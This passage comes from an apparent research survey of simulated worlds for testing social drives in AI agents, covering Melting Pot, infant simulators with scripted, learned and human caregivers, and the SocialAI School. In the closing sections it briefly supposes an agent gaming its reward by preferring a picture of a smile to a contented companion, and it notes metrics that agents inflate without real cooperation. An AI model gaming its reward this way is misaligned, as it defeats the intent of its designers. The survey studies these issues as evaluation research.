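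In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind held a public contest on the suite at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. According to the entry page on AIcrowd, success would require "true cooperative intelligence". Twenty-three teams took part. In the final phase, each team could submit up to three entries. The organisers ran each entry in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with 80 episodes in most scenarios. The score was again the per-capita return of the tested agents, scaled so that 1 matched the best of the version 2.0 baselines.

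The winning team wrote its policy by hand for the particular substrates, which shows that an agent can score highly without a general capacity to cooperate, let alone a social drive.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, looked for the same problem in the other entries. They labelled
 each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it demands, and fitted a statistical model in which an entry is more likely to succeed the more its ability exceeds the demand. From the scores, the model estimates a profile of abilities for each entry. The top entries were more likely than others to score well in scenarios that demanded no prosocial ability, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger abilities in particular kinds of cooperation. These profiles depend on the quality of the labels, which Tešić and colleagues want to see refined. Still, the result fits the organisers' view.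 The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares what the top twelve teams' agents earned with what the background agents earned, and uses the comparison to support adding other measures to the tested agents' average.

The successor, the Concordia Contest, replaces trained game players with agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) keeps the older contest's premise that cooperation should continue when partners change.

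### Faster worlds and finer drives

Melting Pot scenarios take little work to design, but training in them is slow. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rewrote nine of the Melting Pot environments so that thousands of copies run at once on a graphics processor. On the same machine, a billion steps of Coins take about 3 hours in their version and about 150 hours in the original with a common training library. For tests of social drives, this speed may matter more than any single score, because a researcher can raise many groups of agents under slightly different drives.

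Guo and colleagues did something close to this. In one of their methods each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

*U*ᵢ = *s* *r*ᵢ + (1 – *s*) / (*n* – 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

They describe each setting by the weight of another agent's reward relative to the agent's own, which is the *w* of the apple example apart from the overall scale. In a group of seven, *w* = 0.5 means that an agent keeps a quarter of its reward and receives an eighth of everyone else's. Their returns, for agents that trained together, were:

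| Weight on others' reward | Clean Up | Commons Harvest: Open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 |

In Clean Up, caring half as much about others as about oneself worked better than caring equally, probably because agents could still tell which of their own actions had earned rewards. The best result varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 340. In the apple field, a weight of 0.25 made hardly any difference. A researcher who had tested only that weight in the apple field would have reported that the drive had no effect, even though it greatly changed the group in Clean Up.

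The two worlds differ in what tempts an agent to defect. Guo and colleagues mixed cooperative and selfish agents in varying proportions and plotted the average return of each kind against the number of cooperators in a Schelling diagram. In the apple field they found "fear", where an agent does better by defecting if some of the others defect, but better by cooperating if everybody else cooperates. A single defector could do severe damage by eating the last apple in a patch. In Clean Up they found "greed", where an agent does better by defecting when enough of the others are cooperating.

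Clean Up is a better place than the apple field to look for a social drive. Agents in the apple field may cooperate without any concern for others, only confidence that they will hold back. An agent that keeps cleaning the river in Clean Up while enough others clean it gives up food for the group's benefit.

They also counted cooperative acts directly, such as the number of river squares cleaned, but some of these counts can also be misleading. In the apple field, cooperation is measured by the number of apples left on the map. Agents with a strongly altruistic reward sometimes left apples for one another that nobody ate, and in extreme cases ate none, so they scored very high on cooperation despite a poor harvest.

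Most other recent work on the suite studies how skillfully agents interact with unfamiliar partners. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five substrates and tests them on a sixth, so both the partners and the environment are unfamiliar. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) gives an agent with a limited view of its surroundings a way to infer what its partner is doing out of sight. This method had the best average in a comparison on two other games and one Melting Pot substrate. Because each study selects its own environments, their results can't be combined to assess performance across the whole suite. Even suite-wide results would be weak evidence about agents' drives, because an agent that predicts its partner well can use the prediction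 to help or to cheat.

### Which social capacities come within reach

The suite tests a wide range of short-term behaviour among near-equals, including restraint, reciprocity, conventions, division of labour, property and deception. Some scenarios also test how agents choose partners. In Boat Race, players cross a river in pairs eight times, and in one scenario only one of the tested agent's five possible partners rows properly. The agent has to find that partner, by trying them in turn or by watching the other boats, and then stay with it.

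Melting Pot lacks much of what the two drives described by Byrnes depend on. The prosocial agents read other players' rewards straight from the simulator, so they never have to infer suffering from behaviour, and they cannot overlook it or look away. A version of Sympathy Reward that relied on perception would have little information to use, since the players are figures eight pixels square, without faces or voices. The designers also left out language, though they saw no reason why others could not add it. Hunger exists in only a few substrates, such as Daycare and a fruit market. Elsewhere food is worth points, and an agent that gets none suffers no further harm. No players are related to each other, even in Daycare.

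The short episodes, about seventeen minutes at one decision per second, are harder to fix by adding another substrate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma world, players can recognise one another by colour, but the colours change at every reset, so an agent can't recognise a player that helped it in an earlier episode. If a drive responds only to friends, the agent has to make a friend within a single episode for the drive to have any effect.

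## Simulated infants with scripted, learned and human-operated caregivers

Developmental robotics builds machines meant to learn as infants do. Unlike Melting Pot, its simulators start with a body that can do very little. The agent has eyes, skin and weak muscles, and sometimes a stomach that empties. The caregiver is harder to build than the infant, because something has to decide how it responds each time the infant moves or cries.

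### SEDRo and its mother character

*SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt from the University of Texas at Arlington, described an unfinished simulated environment meant to take an agent from the womb to the age of 12 months. The agent sees nothing in the womb. For the first three months after birth, it is short-sighted and cannot move about. Later it sits, crawls and babbles, and finally it walks and says its first words. Its body stays the same throughout, but the maximum force of its muscles rises with age.

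SEDRo reports how much food is in the agent's stomach but gives the agent no reward. The agent's own program has to determine whether that amount is pleasant or unpleasant. This makes SEDRo well suited to testing social drives, because researchers can change a drive without changing the simulated environment.

*Modeling Social Interaction for Baby in Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics* (Mondol, Pothula and Park, 2020) concentrates on the mother character. The mother feeds the baby at set times and whenever the baby cries. She also holds up toys and names them. The agent receives her speech as text, one letter per time frame. To add a new interaction, the team picks one from the research literature, writes a scene, uses motion capture to record actors performing it, and adds the recording to the schedule. Some scenes play at fixed times, and others play when the baby coos or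 touches a toy. Pothula and colleagues considered the lack of real back-and-forth a major limitation. They stopped at 12 months partly because talk between mother and baby is mostly one-way until then.

The mother's simplicity also creates a difficulty for a social drive. The mother has no needs, so nothing the infant does can help or hurt it. A short list of triggers predicts everything the mother does, and an agent that learns by predicting its surroundings would probably learn that list. The agent would then have little use for the concept of a person who feels pleased or upset, which Sympathy Reward needs.

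SEDRo's designers planned to measure progress with experiments from developmental psychology. In the one they had built, a rod moves behind a box that hides its middle. Babies under about three months seem to perceive two separate rods, while babies over four months perceive one and are surprised if removing the box shows two. SEDRo records where the agent looks, so a researcher can compare its gaze with the babies'. The planned tests covered vision, joint attention, movement, language and reasoning, but not concern for others. They could still help to explain why a drive such as concern fails to appear, since an agent that sees its half-hidden mother as several unrelated objects cannot sympathise with her.

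### MIMo and its growing body

MIMo, the Multi-Modal Infant Model, began as a simulated infant with no caregiver. In *MIMo*, Mattern, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) preferred simulation to a physical robot because robots are expensive, break easily and have nothing like human skin. A simulation can also run faster than real time, which matters for a process that takes months. MIMo's body is built from spheres and capsules in the proportions of an 18-month-old, and it has two eyes, a sense of balance and touch sensors over the whole body. It can show six emotions, each as a different picture on the surface of its head. In the demonstrations it learned to reach, stand up, touch parts of its own body and catch a ball, though Mattern and colleagues do not present these as faithful models of how infants learn.

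The second version of MIMo covers every age from birth to 24 months. In *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model*, López, Lenz and colleagues (2025) scaled the simulated infant's size, weight and strength to measurements of real children, blurred its vision according to age, and added delays for signals travelling to and from the brain. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the infant still learned to reach a target, but it took longer and its hand moved less smoothly. A researcher sets the age at the start of an experiment, so simulating a whole infancy would require a series of runs in increasingly large bodies, with the agent's learning carried over from one run to the next. López and colleagues listed social partners among the things MIMo still needed.

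### A caregiver made from recordings

In *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) gave a simulated infant a simulated caregiver. At the Czech Technical University in Prague, they recorded an actor in a motion-capture suit with 43 markers as she held and caressed a newborn-sized doll. They built a simulated woman from the same simple shapes as MIMo, adjusted her limbs to the actor's measurements, and made her follow the recorded markers. The doll had markers only on its head. The simulated infant lies limp rather than copying the doll's pose, and the physics engine calculates how the caregiver's arms and chest support it. This makes the infant's posture less accurate but keeps the contacts between the two bodies physically consistent.

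In three of the eight scenarios, the caregiver holds the infant in her arms, swaying or lifting it to her chest. Two are shoulder holds, two add caressing of the back, and in one she holds the infant away from her, face to face. The longest scenario has 4,000 frames and lasts at most 40 seconds. If it lasts the full 40 seconds, all eight together last about 3 minutes and 43 seconds, which is less than 1% of the close care a BaYaka infant gets in a day.

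About three thousand sensors cover the newborn's skin, most densely on the hands and feet. The physics engine computes a single point of contact when two rigid bodies meet, so the program spreads the force over neighbouring sensors to imitate soft flesh. It then labels each contact as coming from the infant's own body, the caregiver or the surroundings. Vaculinova and Hoffmann added the labels because people process a touch differently depending on who or what caused it. Observers can't easily collect such data from video, which doesn't show the infant's back or how hard anyone presses.

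The labels are useful to an experimenter, but giving them to the agent would remove a problem that a real infant has to solve. The infant has to work out which touches come from someone else, perhaps by noticing that it did not move. If a candidate drive rewarded every contact labelled "caregiver", Byrnes's problem of unlabelled concepts would never arise.

To check the contacts, Vaculinova and Hoffmann covered the actor's upper body in fresh paint and had her hold the doll in three still poses. They photographed the paint that came off on the doll and compared it with the sensors that fired in the simulation. The simulation found most of the touched areas, though not always in quite the right place. It mainly missed contacts on the head, partly because a sphere poorly matches a head's shape and partly because the markers kept the doll's head from settling into the actor's arms. The check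 did not test the simulated forces, because paint doesn't show how hard two bodies touched, or contacts during movement, because the poses were still.

In a second comparison, the simulated infant's hands touched its own body about as often as those of real infants lying on their backs, but for a different reason. Real infants touch themselves because they are exploring. The simulated infant cannot control its limbs, and its hands touch its body when the caregiver's movements press them there. Vaculinova and Hoffmann point out that studying exploration requires an infant that acts.

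The replayed caregiver likewise cannot respond to its partner. If a learning agent controlled the infant's muscles, it could squirm or go stiff, but the recording would continue unchanged. The agent could learn what being held feels like, and perhaps what usually comes next, but not that anyone responds to it. However, replay allows every infant to receive exactly the same care. When Vaculinova and Hoffmann replayed the scenarios with a two-month-old body, the caregiver touched its torso relatively more and, in several holds, its legs less, because the larger infant no longer nestled in her arms. Only the body had changed, so the difference must have come from the body. Vaculinova and Hoffmann hope eventually to simulate an infant and caregiver who react to each other.

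### Caregivers that learn

A simulated caregiver can become responsive by learning alongside the infant. Tsubamoto and Horii (2026), in *Dynamic Representational Synchrony through Collective Predictive Coding*, built such a pair with almost no physical body. The infant has two homeostatic needs, which are to keep its energy and its temperature near a set point. Each has six levels, giving 36 possible states. Parent and infant jointly choose among five actions. Eating raises energy by two levels, while playing, warming and cooling each lower it by one and sleeping does not lower it. During eating, play or sleep, the temperature has a 20% chance of drifting further towards the nearer extreme.

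Each partner lacks something the other has. The parent knows what every action does to the infant's body, but has to learn what the infant's outward signs mean. The infant feels its own state but has to learn what the actions do. They agree on an action by exchanging signs. One proposes a sign, and the other accepts it with probability

min(1, *p*(proposed) / *p*(current)),

where *p* is how suitable the listener finds each sign, judged only from its own knowledge. Suppose the current sign means "sleep" and the infant proposes "eat". If the parent gives "sleep" a probability of 0.4 and "eat" 0.1, it accepts a quarter of the time. If the numbers were the other way round, it would always accept.

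Tsubamoto and Horii ran the version with negotiation ten times for 1,000 rounds, and did the same with versions in which the parent or the infant always decided. The infant stayed in the best condition with negotiation, and did better when the parent decided than when it decided itself. The two agents' estimates of the infant's state came to match after about 20 rounds, though both agents took about 500 to finish learning. The parent could manage without reading the infant's signs well because it remembered what they had just done, and an infant that has eaten is probably not hungry.

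The model cannot show why a parent would care about the infant, because both agents have the same built-in preferences about the infant's body. This amounts to a complete coupling, a link by which another's distress counts as one's own. The parent also has no hunger or tiredness that could compete with these preferences. Testing a caregiver's social drive would require giving the caregiver its own needs and weakening the coupling.

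The signs are also fixed in advance, one for each action. If the agents had been free to choose meanings, each pair could have settled on a private code. Five signs can be matched one-to-one with five actions in 120 ways. If an infant moved to a parent from another pair, on average only one of its five signs would keep its meaning. Pothula and colleagues had a similar worry about languages that artificial agents invent among themselves, since the symbols are arbitrary and people do not share them.

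A private code between an infant and its caregiver confounds tests of attachment. An infant that thrives with its own caregiver and ignores a stranger looks attached, but it may just not understand the stranger. Swapping caregivers between pairs during the upbringing should help, as should including a few signals with fixed meanings, such as an innate cry.

### Human caregivers

People are the most responsive caregivers available. BabyX is a realistic simulated infant on a screen that smiles, laughs, cries or gets frustrated in response to an adult's voice, gestures and expressions, according to the University of Auckland's *Digital infant in world-first psychology research* (2024). Psychologists use it to study the adult, because researchers cannot make a real infant behave differently to see what the caregiver does, as Henderson explains in *Uncovering How Infants' Communicative Signals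 Shape Caregivers' Responsiveness with Baby-X* (2025). Bednarski, Henderson and Sagar report in *Modulating Joint Coordinated Engagement between Caregivers and an AI-Driven Simulation* (2025) that caregivers adjust their behaviour to the simulation's cues. This suggests that people might be able to bring up simulated infants, although nobody has used BabyX for that.

*Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* recounts an older experiment that came closer to testing a drive. Ogino and colleagues had a person play the parent to a virtual infant whose pleasure rose with the pleasure it perceived in the person. This resembles Sympathy Reward, but the aim was to reproduce how infants react, including when a parent stops responding. *A motivation model for interaction between parent and child* also describes a version with a simulated parent, in which the agents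 recognised actions from images recorded in the sessions with people. Such recordings let researchers reuse some of the human material without bringing participants back.

Pothula and colleagues suggested that people could look after SEDRo's baby through virtual reality. The main obstacle is time, because a simulation with a person in it cannot run faster than real time. At 2,000 working hours a year, one caregiver would need more than ten years to cover the 21,000 waking hours of one simulated child's first five years. Adding a twin without the drive would double that, and ten copies of each would take 210 years of work.

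### Comparing the options

| Caregiver | Example | Responds to | Main cost | Repeatability | Private conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | MIMo extension | nothing | motion capture of each scene | exact | none, as the caregiver cannot adapt |
| Scripted rules | SEDRo | listed triggers, such as crying | writing and recording each scene | high | none, but the infant may learn to exploit a trigger |
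| Learned | Tsubamoto and Horii | whatever it has learned to read | computing time | high with the same random numbers, otherwise variable | serious, unless the meanings of signs are fixed |
| Human | BabyX | almost anything a person would notice | hours of a person's time | low | possible, but people bring signals that others share |

Scripts can be more flexible than SEDRo's. *Less is More* (2025) reviews a model in which an infant learns to point at objects. The caregiver accepts vague pointing at first and becomes stricter with each success, and the infant learns faster than with a caregiver who is strict from the start. (A caregiver could also run on a language model, which would bring broad human knowledge along with problems of its own.)

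Once a caregiver adapts to the infant, though, twins with and without a candidate drive no longer have the same upbringing. Suppose the twin with the drive watches its caregiver more closely, gets better lessons as a result and ends up more helpful. The drive caused the helpfulness, but perhaps only through the lessons. To find out, a researcher could record the care this twin received and replay it to an agent without the drive. If that agent became equally helpful, the lessons would be enough without the drive. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because the recorded care would not fit what the second agent was doing very well.

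Research on real infants offers a way to measure how much that poor fit matters. In *Can Infants Perceive and Learn New Information from Extended Reality?*, some infants met a partner in the same room, some met a life-sized projection of a partner who could see them and respond, and some saw a recording projected in the same way. A difference between the two projected groups must come from the partner's responses, since the picture is the same size and in the same place. Researchers could test simulated infants with the same drive in both projected conditions before comparing different drives.

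### Tong Tong and TongSIM

The most ambitious claims about a simulated child come from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, a talk abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, introduces Tong Tong, a digital "little girl" that lives and learns continuously in simulated physical and social surroundings. Tong Tong generates plans and actions from its own value system. The abstract puts its intelligence at the level of a three- to four-year-old, as measured by the Tong Test, which BIGAI designed itself. The abstract also proposes that morality and social norms emerge from the underlying framework, and presents this as a solution to AI safety.

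If all this is right, Tong Tong is very close to the kind of experiment Byrnes's proposal calls for. But the abstract only announces the system, without describing its reward function, who looked after Tong Tong or for how long, or any comparison with a version that had different values. Without these details, nobody can tell whether any kindness in its behaviour comes from innate values, its upbringing or rules a programmer wrote.

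BIGAI's simulation platform is much better documented. In *TongSIM*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe 115 indoor scenes, from flats and cafés to a medieval castle, and a connected town with schools, homes, shops and traffic. Rules and language models control characters that can cook, mop, read and sleep, and people can enter through virtual-reality headsets. The code is public, so other researchers could place a simulated infant and a human-operated caregiver in one of the flats.

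The published tests measure other things. In one, an agent tidies up paper balls scattered through several rooms. A standard learning algorithm succeeded in 60% of attempts, while people succeeded every time. In another, five agents search a flooded area for supplies, and each item takes two agents to collect. Agents that shared information during training earned an average of 19.2 points each, compared with 14.8 for agents that trained independently. Agents earn points for collecting items, so self-interest is a confound here, as in Daycare.

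### Must a simulated infant resemble a real one?

In *Virtually Impossible* (2025), Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues object to any use of virtual humans to study people. They argue that a finding about a virtual human applies to real ones only if the two are sufficiently alike in five respects: how their minds select actions, their bodies and surroundings, their evolutionary and personal histories, their social and cultural setting, and the institutions around them. Nobody can currently establish likeness in any of these respects. Even results from laboratory animals, which share our ancestry, are often misleading, and fewer than 8% of promising cancer treatments developed in animals have succeeded in people.

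In their view, similar behaviour is not enough. They imagine a program that copies the face of an old pocket watch and turns the hands at the right speeds. It won't stop if nobody winds it, and nobody can use it to learn what a tighter hairspring would do. Similarly, a simulated toddler that comforts a crying doll may do so for reasons that no child has. Personal history is a particular problem for simulated upbringings because beliefs, skills and motives develop slowly and are hard to reproduce in software.

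This is a strong argument against using a simulated childhood to explain real children. It is weaker against using one to test a drive intended for machines. For that, the test agent has to resemble the agent that people will later use, and the simulated world has to resemble the one that agent will enter. These conditions are also hard to meet, but a designer can at least give both agents the same reward function and learning algorithm. The argument applies fully when a designer relies on evidence about people, for example by assuming that an agent needs stable caregivers just as the children in Bucharest did.

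Kugele and colleagues would rather start with very simple artificial creatures that have needs such as food and warmth, and gradually make their world harder. They would judge each creature by how well it meets its own needs, regardless of whether it resembles any animal. This standard is awkward for a social drive, because a creature that gives food away may meet its own needs less well than one that keeps it, and would then score lower for the behaviour the drive is supposed to produce.

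López and colleagues, who built MIMo, accept part of the objection. They call a true digital twin of an infant "simply too daunting" and hope to capture the essence of its interactions. Whether they have succeeded depends on the research question. Vaculinova and Hoffmann's simulator can show which parts of a newborn a certain hold touches, and they could check the result with paint. A researcher could also use the contact labels to test whether a learning agent in that body comes to distinguish a caregiver's touch from its own. However, studying a drive that responds to a hand on the head would first require a better model of the head.

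## Gaze, expression and voice in the SocialAI School and related worlds

In Byrnes's account, innate detectors respond to faces, gait, speech and touch, so a simulated world needs to include these cues or substitutes for them. Vaculinova and Hoffmann's simulated skin could supply touch, but most simulated worlds offer little of the rest. The designer has to choose what will stand in for a face or a voice, and that choice affects what a test of a social drive can show.

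### From a crude detector to a learned concept

The detectors respond to rough patterns of shape and movement, so they produce both false alarms and misses. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes compares them to a circuit for spotting venomous spiders, which also reacts to centipedes and misses an odd-looking spider that sits still. *Evolutionary and Neural Bases of the Sense of Animacy* (2021) gives a reason for animals to have unlearned detectors, because a primate that had to learn to avoid venomous snakes would probably die at its first encounter. A fast learner might discover without them that some objects move by themselves, but this would not give it a reason to care about those objects.

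A detector still has to connect to what the animal later learns, and Byrnes works through an example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Between 13 and 16 hours after a gosling hatches, a crude detector in its brain responds to anything roughly like a mother. Each time, it trains a learning circuit to give a high score to whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, and the circuit keeps responding to the particular thing it learned, which is usually a goose but can be a boot or a box. The detector doesn't need a concept of a mother, and because the circuit's output always goes to the same place, nothing has to label what it learned. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in reasoning about mechanisms and does not vouch for the details about geese.

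Byrnes thinks people work similarly, except that the detectors switch on a general signal for "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). Learned associations can later switch this signal on when nobody is there. While it is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations. A circuit trained by the person's own experience of pain then responds to whatever feeling seems to fit the other person, which signals to the innate drive that somebody else is in pain. Byrnes is less sure of this step than of the detectors.

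Eye contact has a special role because someone who looks you in the eye is usually thinking about you. A person whose circuit fires mostly at such moments learns to want to be liked, while someone whose circuit fires mostly when others are attending to something else learns to want them to feel good in general. Byrnes uses this to explain why some people care more about approval and others more about people's welfare. If he is right, how often simulated peers are scripted to look at an agent partly determines whether the same circuit produces Approval Reward or Sympathy Reward. Two laboratories could therefore test identical drives and get different characters because their simulated peers looked at the agents at different rates.

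### How the SocialAI School codes a person

In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) built a collection of small grid worlds based on experiments in developmental psychology. They drew on Michael Tomasello, who argues that at about nine months children begin to share attention with a partner, each aware that the other is attending too. This lets a child work out what pointing means. If the two are looking for a ball and the partner points at a cupboard, the child can infer that the ball is inside. They also drew on Jerome Bruner's concepts of "formats", which are routines such as peek-a-boo with a fixed structure and varying details, and "scaffolding", in which an adult does the hard parts of a task and gradually hands them over to the child.

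The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it, each described by a few integers. It can move, use objects and say any of 64 phrases, built from four templates and sixteen nouns. Its partner is a scripted peer, described by seven integers: object type, position, colour, attitude (cooperative or competitive), gaze direction, pointing direction and last action. The agent receives the peer's speech as text. It gets a reward for eating an apple, and the reward is smaller the longer it takes.

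In many tasks, the room contains two similar objects, such as boxes, and only one gives access to the apple. Trying the wrong one blocks both. The peer indicates the right one, usually after making eye contact with the agent. Eye contact occurs when the agent and the peer stand in the same row or column and face each other.

With this code, the agent does not have to learn several things that a child does. *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (2024) explains that by the age of two, children know that another person may see something they do not. The ability to picture how a scene looks from that person's position first appears at around four and keeps improving for years. The gaze integer is already relative to the agent, so the simulator has done a related rotation for it. The attitude integer may matter even more for social drives, because Sympathy Reward depends on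 whether the agent regards someone as a friend, and a child has to learn who is a friend from how people behave.

### What the agents learned from their peer

Kovač and colleagues trained agents to follow pointing with five kinds of object. The agents also practised opening a single door with no peer present, and then faced two doors and a pointing peer. They succeeded in 95.2% of the training tasks but only 45.2% of the time with the two doors, which is about what guessing would achieve. Agents that learned from spoken colour names succeeded in 95.9% of the training tasks and also failed with the two doors. In the experiment that inspired this one, 14-month-old children followed a point to a hidden toy.

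A third group of agents received only the hints "cold", "warm" or "hot", and averaged 71.4% in training. Two of the eight runs had fallen to zero, so the other six must have averaged about 95%. An experimenter who trained only one agent would have had a one-in-four chance of concluding that such hints were impossible to learn.

In the imitation study, agents received apples and a bonus for seeing varied things, which encourages exploration. A peer that turns and moves provides plenty of variety. Agents with a large bonus readily made eye contact but neglected the apple, while agents with a small bonus ignored the peer and worked out each object by trial and error. Neither group could copy the peer's use of an unfamiliar object. The agents with a large bonus might seem sociable, but their reward function contained no social drive. A test that measures interest in others by how often an agent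 looks at them therefore needs a control, such as an object that changes as often as a peer does.

Two further studies tested whether agents understood their partner in more specific ways. In one, the peer named a random colour before the agent had introduced itself and the correct colour afterwards. The agents failed to distinguish the two cases, perhaps because the random colour was right half the time. The other study used a game in which one player pushes a marble across the room and the second pushes it into a machine that produces apples for both. Children who have played one role in such a game learn the other faster. Agents trained in the second role learned the first slightly more slowly than agents that had practised alone with the marble, apparently because they had learned to wait. Adding six other two-player games to the training removed this handicap but gave no advantage, so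 learning one role evidently does not always teach an agent about the other.

The most complex routine required the agent to make eye contact, say "Help, please" and then follow the hot-and-cold hints. An agent with no exploration bonus never learned it from scratch. It succeeded after training that included easier versions, and learned faster if the peer sometimes fetched the apple itself. In a separate study, an agent with an exploration bonus learned the routine without any easier versions and scored 97.9%. Changing the training tasks and changing the reward function can therefore both produce this skill, so an experimenter could not identify the cause from the skill alone.

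All these agents began with no knowledge. Kovač and colleagues also gave language models a text version in which the peer named the colour of the right box. GPT-4 succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, but in only 11 of 20 when its worked examples had involved other objects. Current models are far stronger, so we can infer little about them from these scores. The results for small agents remain relevant to simulated upbringings, which often deliberately start with an agent that knows nothing.

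### Standoff and what another agent has seen

In experiments, a low-ranking chimpanzee competing with a dominant one for food tends to take only what the dominant one cannot see. The SocialAI School includes a version of this task, in which the agent gets its reward only if the peer does not see it eat. The agent did better than one that could not perceive the peer, but worse than one with no peer to avoid.

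In *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues devoted a grid world called Standoff to this kind of contest. Two treats of different sizes go into two of five boxes. The opponent stands closer to the boxes and wins if both players choose the same one. An opaque wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view while the treats arrive or change places. The agent should take the small treat if the opponent knows where the large one is, but otherwise the large one may be available.

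The hardest cases combine several mistakes. Suppose the large treat goes into box 1 while the opponent cannot see. The opponent then watches the small treat go into box 2, and the treats are swapped while its view is blocked again. The opponent knows only about the small treat, so it heads for box 2, which now holds the large one. The agent should therefore choose box 1, which now holds the small treat, even though the opponent has never seen the large one.

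Critics of the original experiments pointed out that an animal could succeed with a rule such as "avoid food that the other's eyes were pointing at", without any idea of what the other knows. In *Standoff*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) tried to defeat such rules with variety. They generated 296 orders of events, which became 47,040 trials once they varied the timing and the boxes. They then trained a small neural network, with no special machinery for representing beliefs, to name the right box. It was at least 97% accurate on the kinds of trial it had trained on. On other kinds, it did well where the same choices happened to be correct and poorly elsewhere. High accuracy after training on every kind of trial is therefore weak evidence that a network understands what its opponent believes, and accuracy on kinds missing from its training would be better evidence.

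Byrnes's theory limits what Standoff can show about drives. He holds that innate social reactions respond directly to what others seem to feel, and only indirectly to what they see or know, so an agent could track its opponent's beliefs perfectly and have no social drive. This also makes Standoff useful alongside a test of helping. Michelson and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent's choice can lead its partner to the treat, and the agent shares the reward. Because the shared reward is a confound, a researcher could remove it and give half of the agents a candidate drive. If an agent exploits its opponent's ignorance in the competitive version but leaves an ignorant partner to search in the helping version, the researcher can largely rule out that it failed to help because it did not know what the partner had missed.

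More recently, the same group examined how agents might acquire this ability. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) starts with a rule-based player that solves a similar game and replaces its parts with neural networks to see which parts an agent can learn from narrow experience. It also compares three ways of giving the agent first-hand experience of not knowing: swapping roles with the opponent, hiding part of its own view, and making it form beliefs from conflicting information. Each could be part of a simulated childhood, since an agent that has lost track of a treat at least has experience of its own to draw on when modeling another's confusion.

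### From another's situation to its face and voice

Some agents judge how others are faring without reading any expression. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and see the joint outcome directly. A fixed number between 0 and 1 sets how much each agent weighs the other's welfare against its own. Because neither agent can misread its partner's situation, the model can show how a given degree of concern affects choices, but not whether that concern would persist after a misunderstanding.

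*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) requires the agent to infer more. In versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, an agent does not observe other agents' rewards, so it applies its own model of what is rewarding to another agent's view of the world. This resembles Byrnes's idea that people interpret others' feelings with circuits trained on their own. If the agent can see the whole map, it only has to recognise an event, such as eating an apple. When each agent sees just 15 by 15 squares, much of the partner's view lies outside the agent's own, and the agent has to judge a situation it has never seen from that angle. The method should fail when the partner has different needs. For example, an agent that likes apples would presumably be pleased when its partner eats one, even if apples are poisonous to the partner.

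Neither model contains a gaze to follow. In 2006, Jochen Triesch and colleagues showed that a simulated infant could learn gaze following from ordinary reward. The infant was rewarded for looking at interesting sights, and its caregiver tended to look at them, so it learned to use the direction of the caregiver's head to find them. Gaze following therefore doesn't prove a social drive either.

The labelling problem is harder for expressions. Sofiane Boucenna, Philippe Gaussier and colleagues found one way to solve it using a physical robot head. The robot made faces according to its internal state while a person imitated it, and it learned to associate the face it saw with the state it was in, so the person's imitation served as a label. Simulated caregivers could imitate infants in the same way, though an infant whose caregiver never did so might not learn to read faces this way. In food-sharing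 worlds, agents have also learned to read a partner's need from its expression.

Tone of voice could be easier to connect to a drive. Around 2000, Cynthia Breazeal's robot Kismet used features such as pitch and loudness to sort speech into approval, prohibition, comfort and bids for attention, without interpreting the words. A similar detector could be a starting point for Approval Reward. The SocialAI School and SEDRo cannot currently be used to test this, because their agents receive speech as text.

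### What a ready-made answer costs

A symbolic channel gives the agent a code, such as "partner distressed = 1", while a perceptual channel gives it pictures or sound from which it has to learn the same thing. Symbolic input takes far less computation to process. Forty-nine squares with six integers each make 294 numbers per step, while a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288, about 42 times as many. One second of speech at a common recording rate adds 16,000. With perceptual input, the agent also needs much more experience to learn which numbers matter.

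The code simplifies the task partly by removing errors, which can change whether a drive works. In the gate example from the start, agent A gave up an apple worth 1 to let B eat three, and its drive gave it half a point for each. Suppose A now has to read B's face, and one time in five it mistakes pleasure for displeasure and loses half a point. Each apple that B eats is then worth 0.5 × (0.8 – 0.2) = 0.3 to A on average. Three are worth 0.9, so A keeps its own apple. A gains by opening the gate only if it reads B correctly more than five times in six. An experimenter who saw only the closed gate might think the drive was too weak, even though its strength hasn't changed.

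Running both channels would separate these explanations. If the drive fails even with a perfect code, poor perception cannot be the reason. If it works with the code and fails with pictures, the researcher can measure how often the agent misreads faces and add errors to the code at the same rate. This takes much less computation than training every agent on pictures. It is only an approximation, because real misreadings are not random and may be most common with strangers or with faces that are turned away.

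An agent can also learn to seek out perceptual errors that earn it reward. If its drive rewards the sight of a smile, it may come to prefer a picture of a smiling face, which is easier to keep in view than a contented companion. This behaviour would not show up in a world where a reliable code marks every companion and its feelings. A designer could test for it by putting portraits, dolls and mirrors in a perceptual world and recording whether the agent spends more effort on them than on its companions.

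## Food-sharing worlds: telling a social drive from an environment payoff

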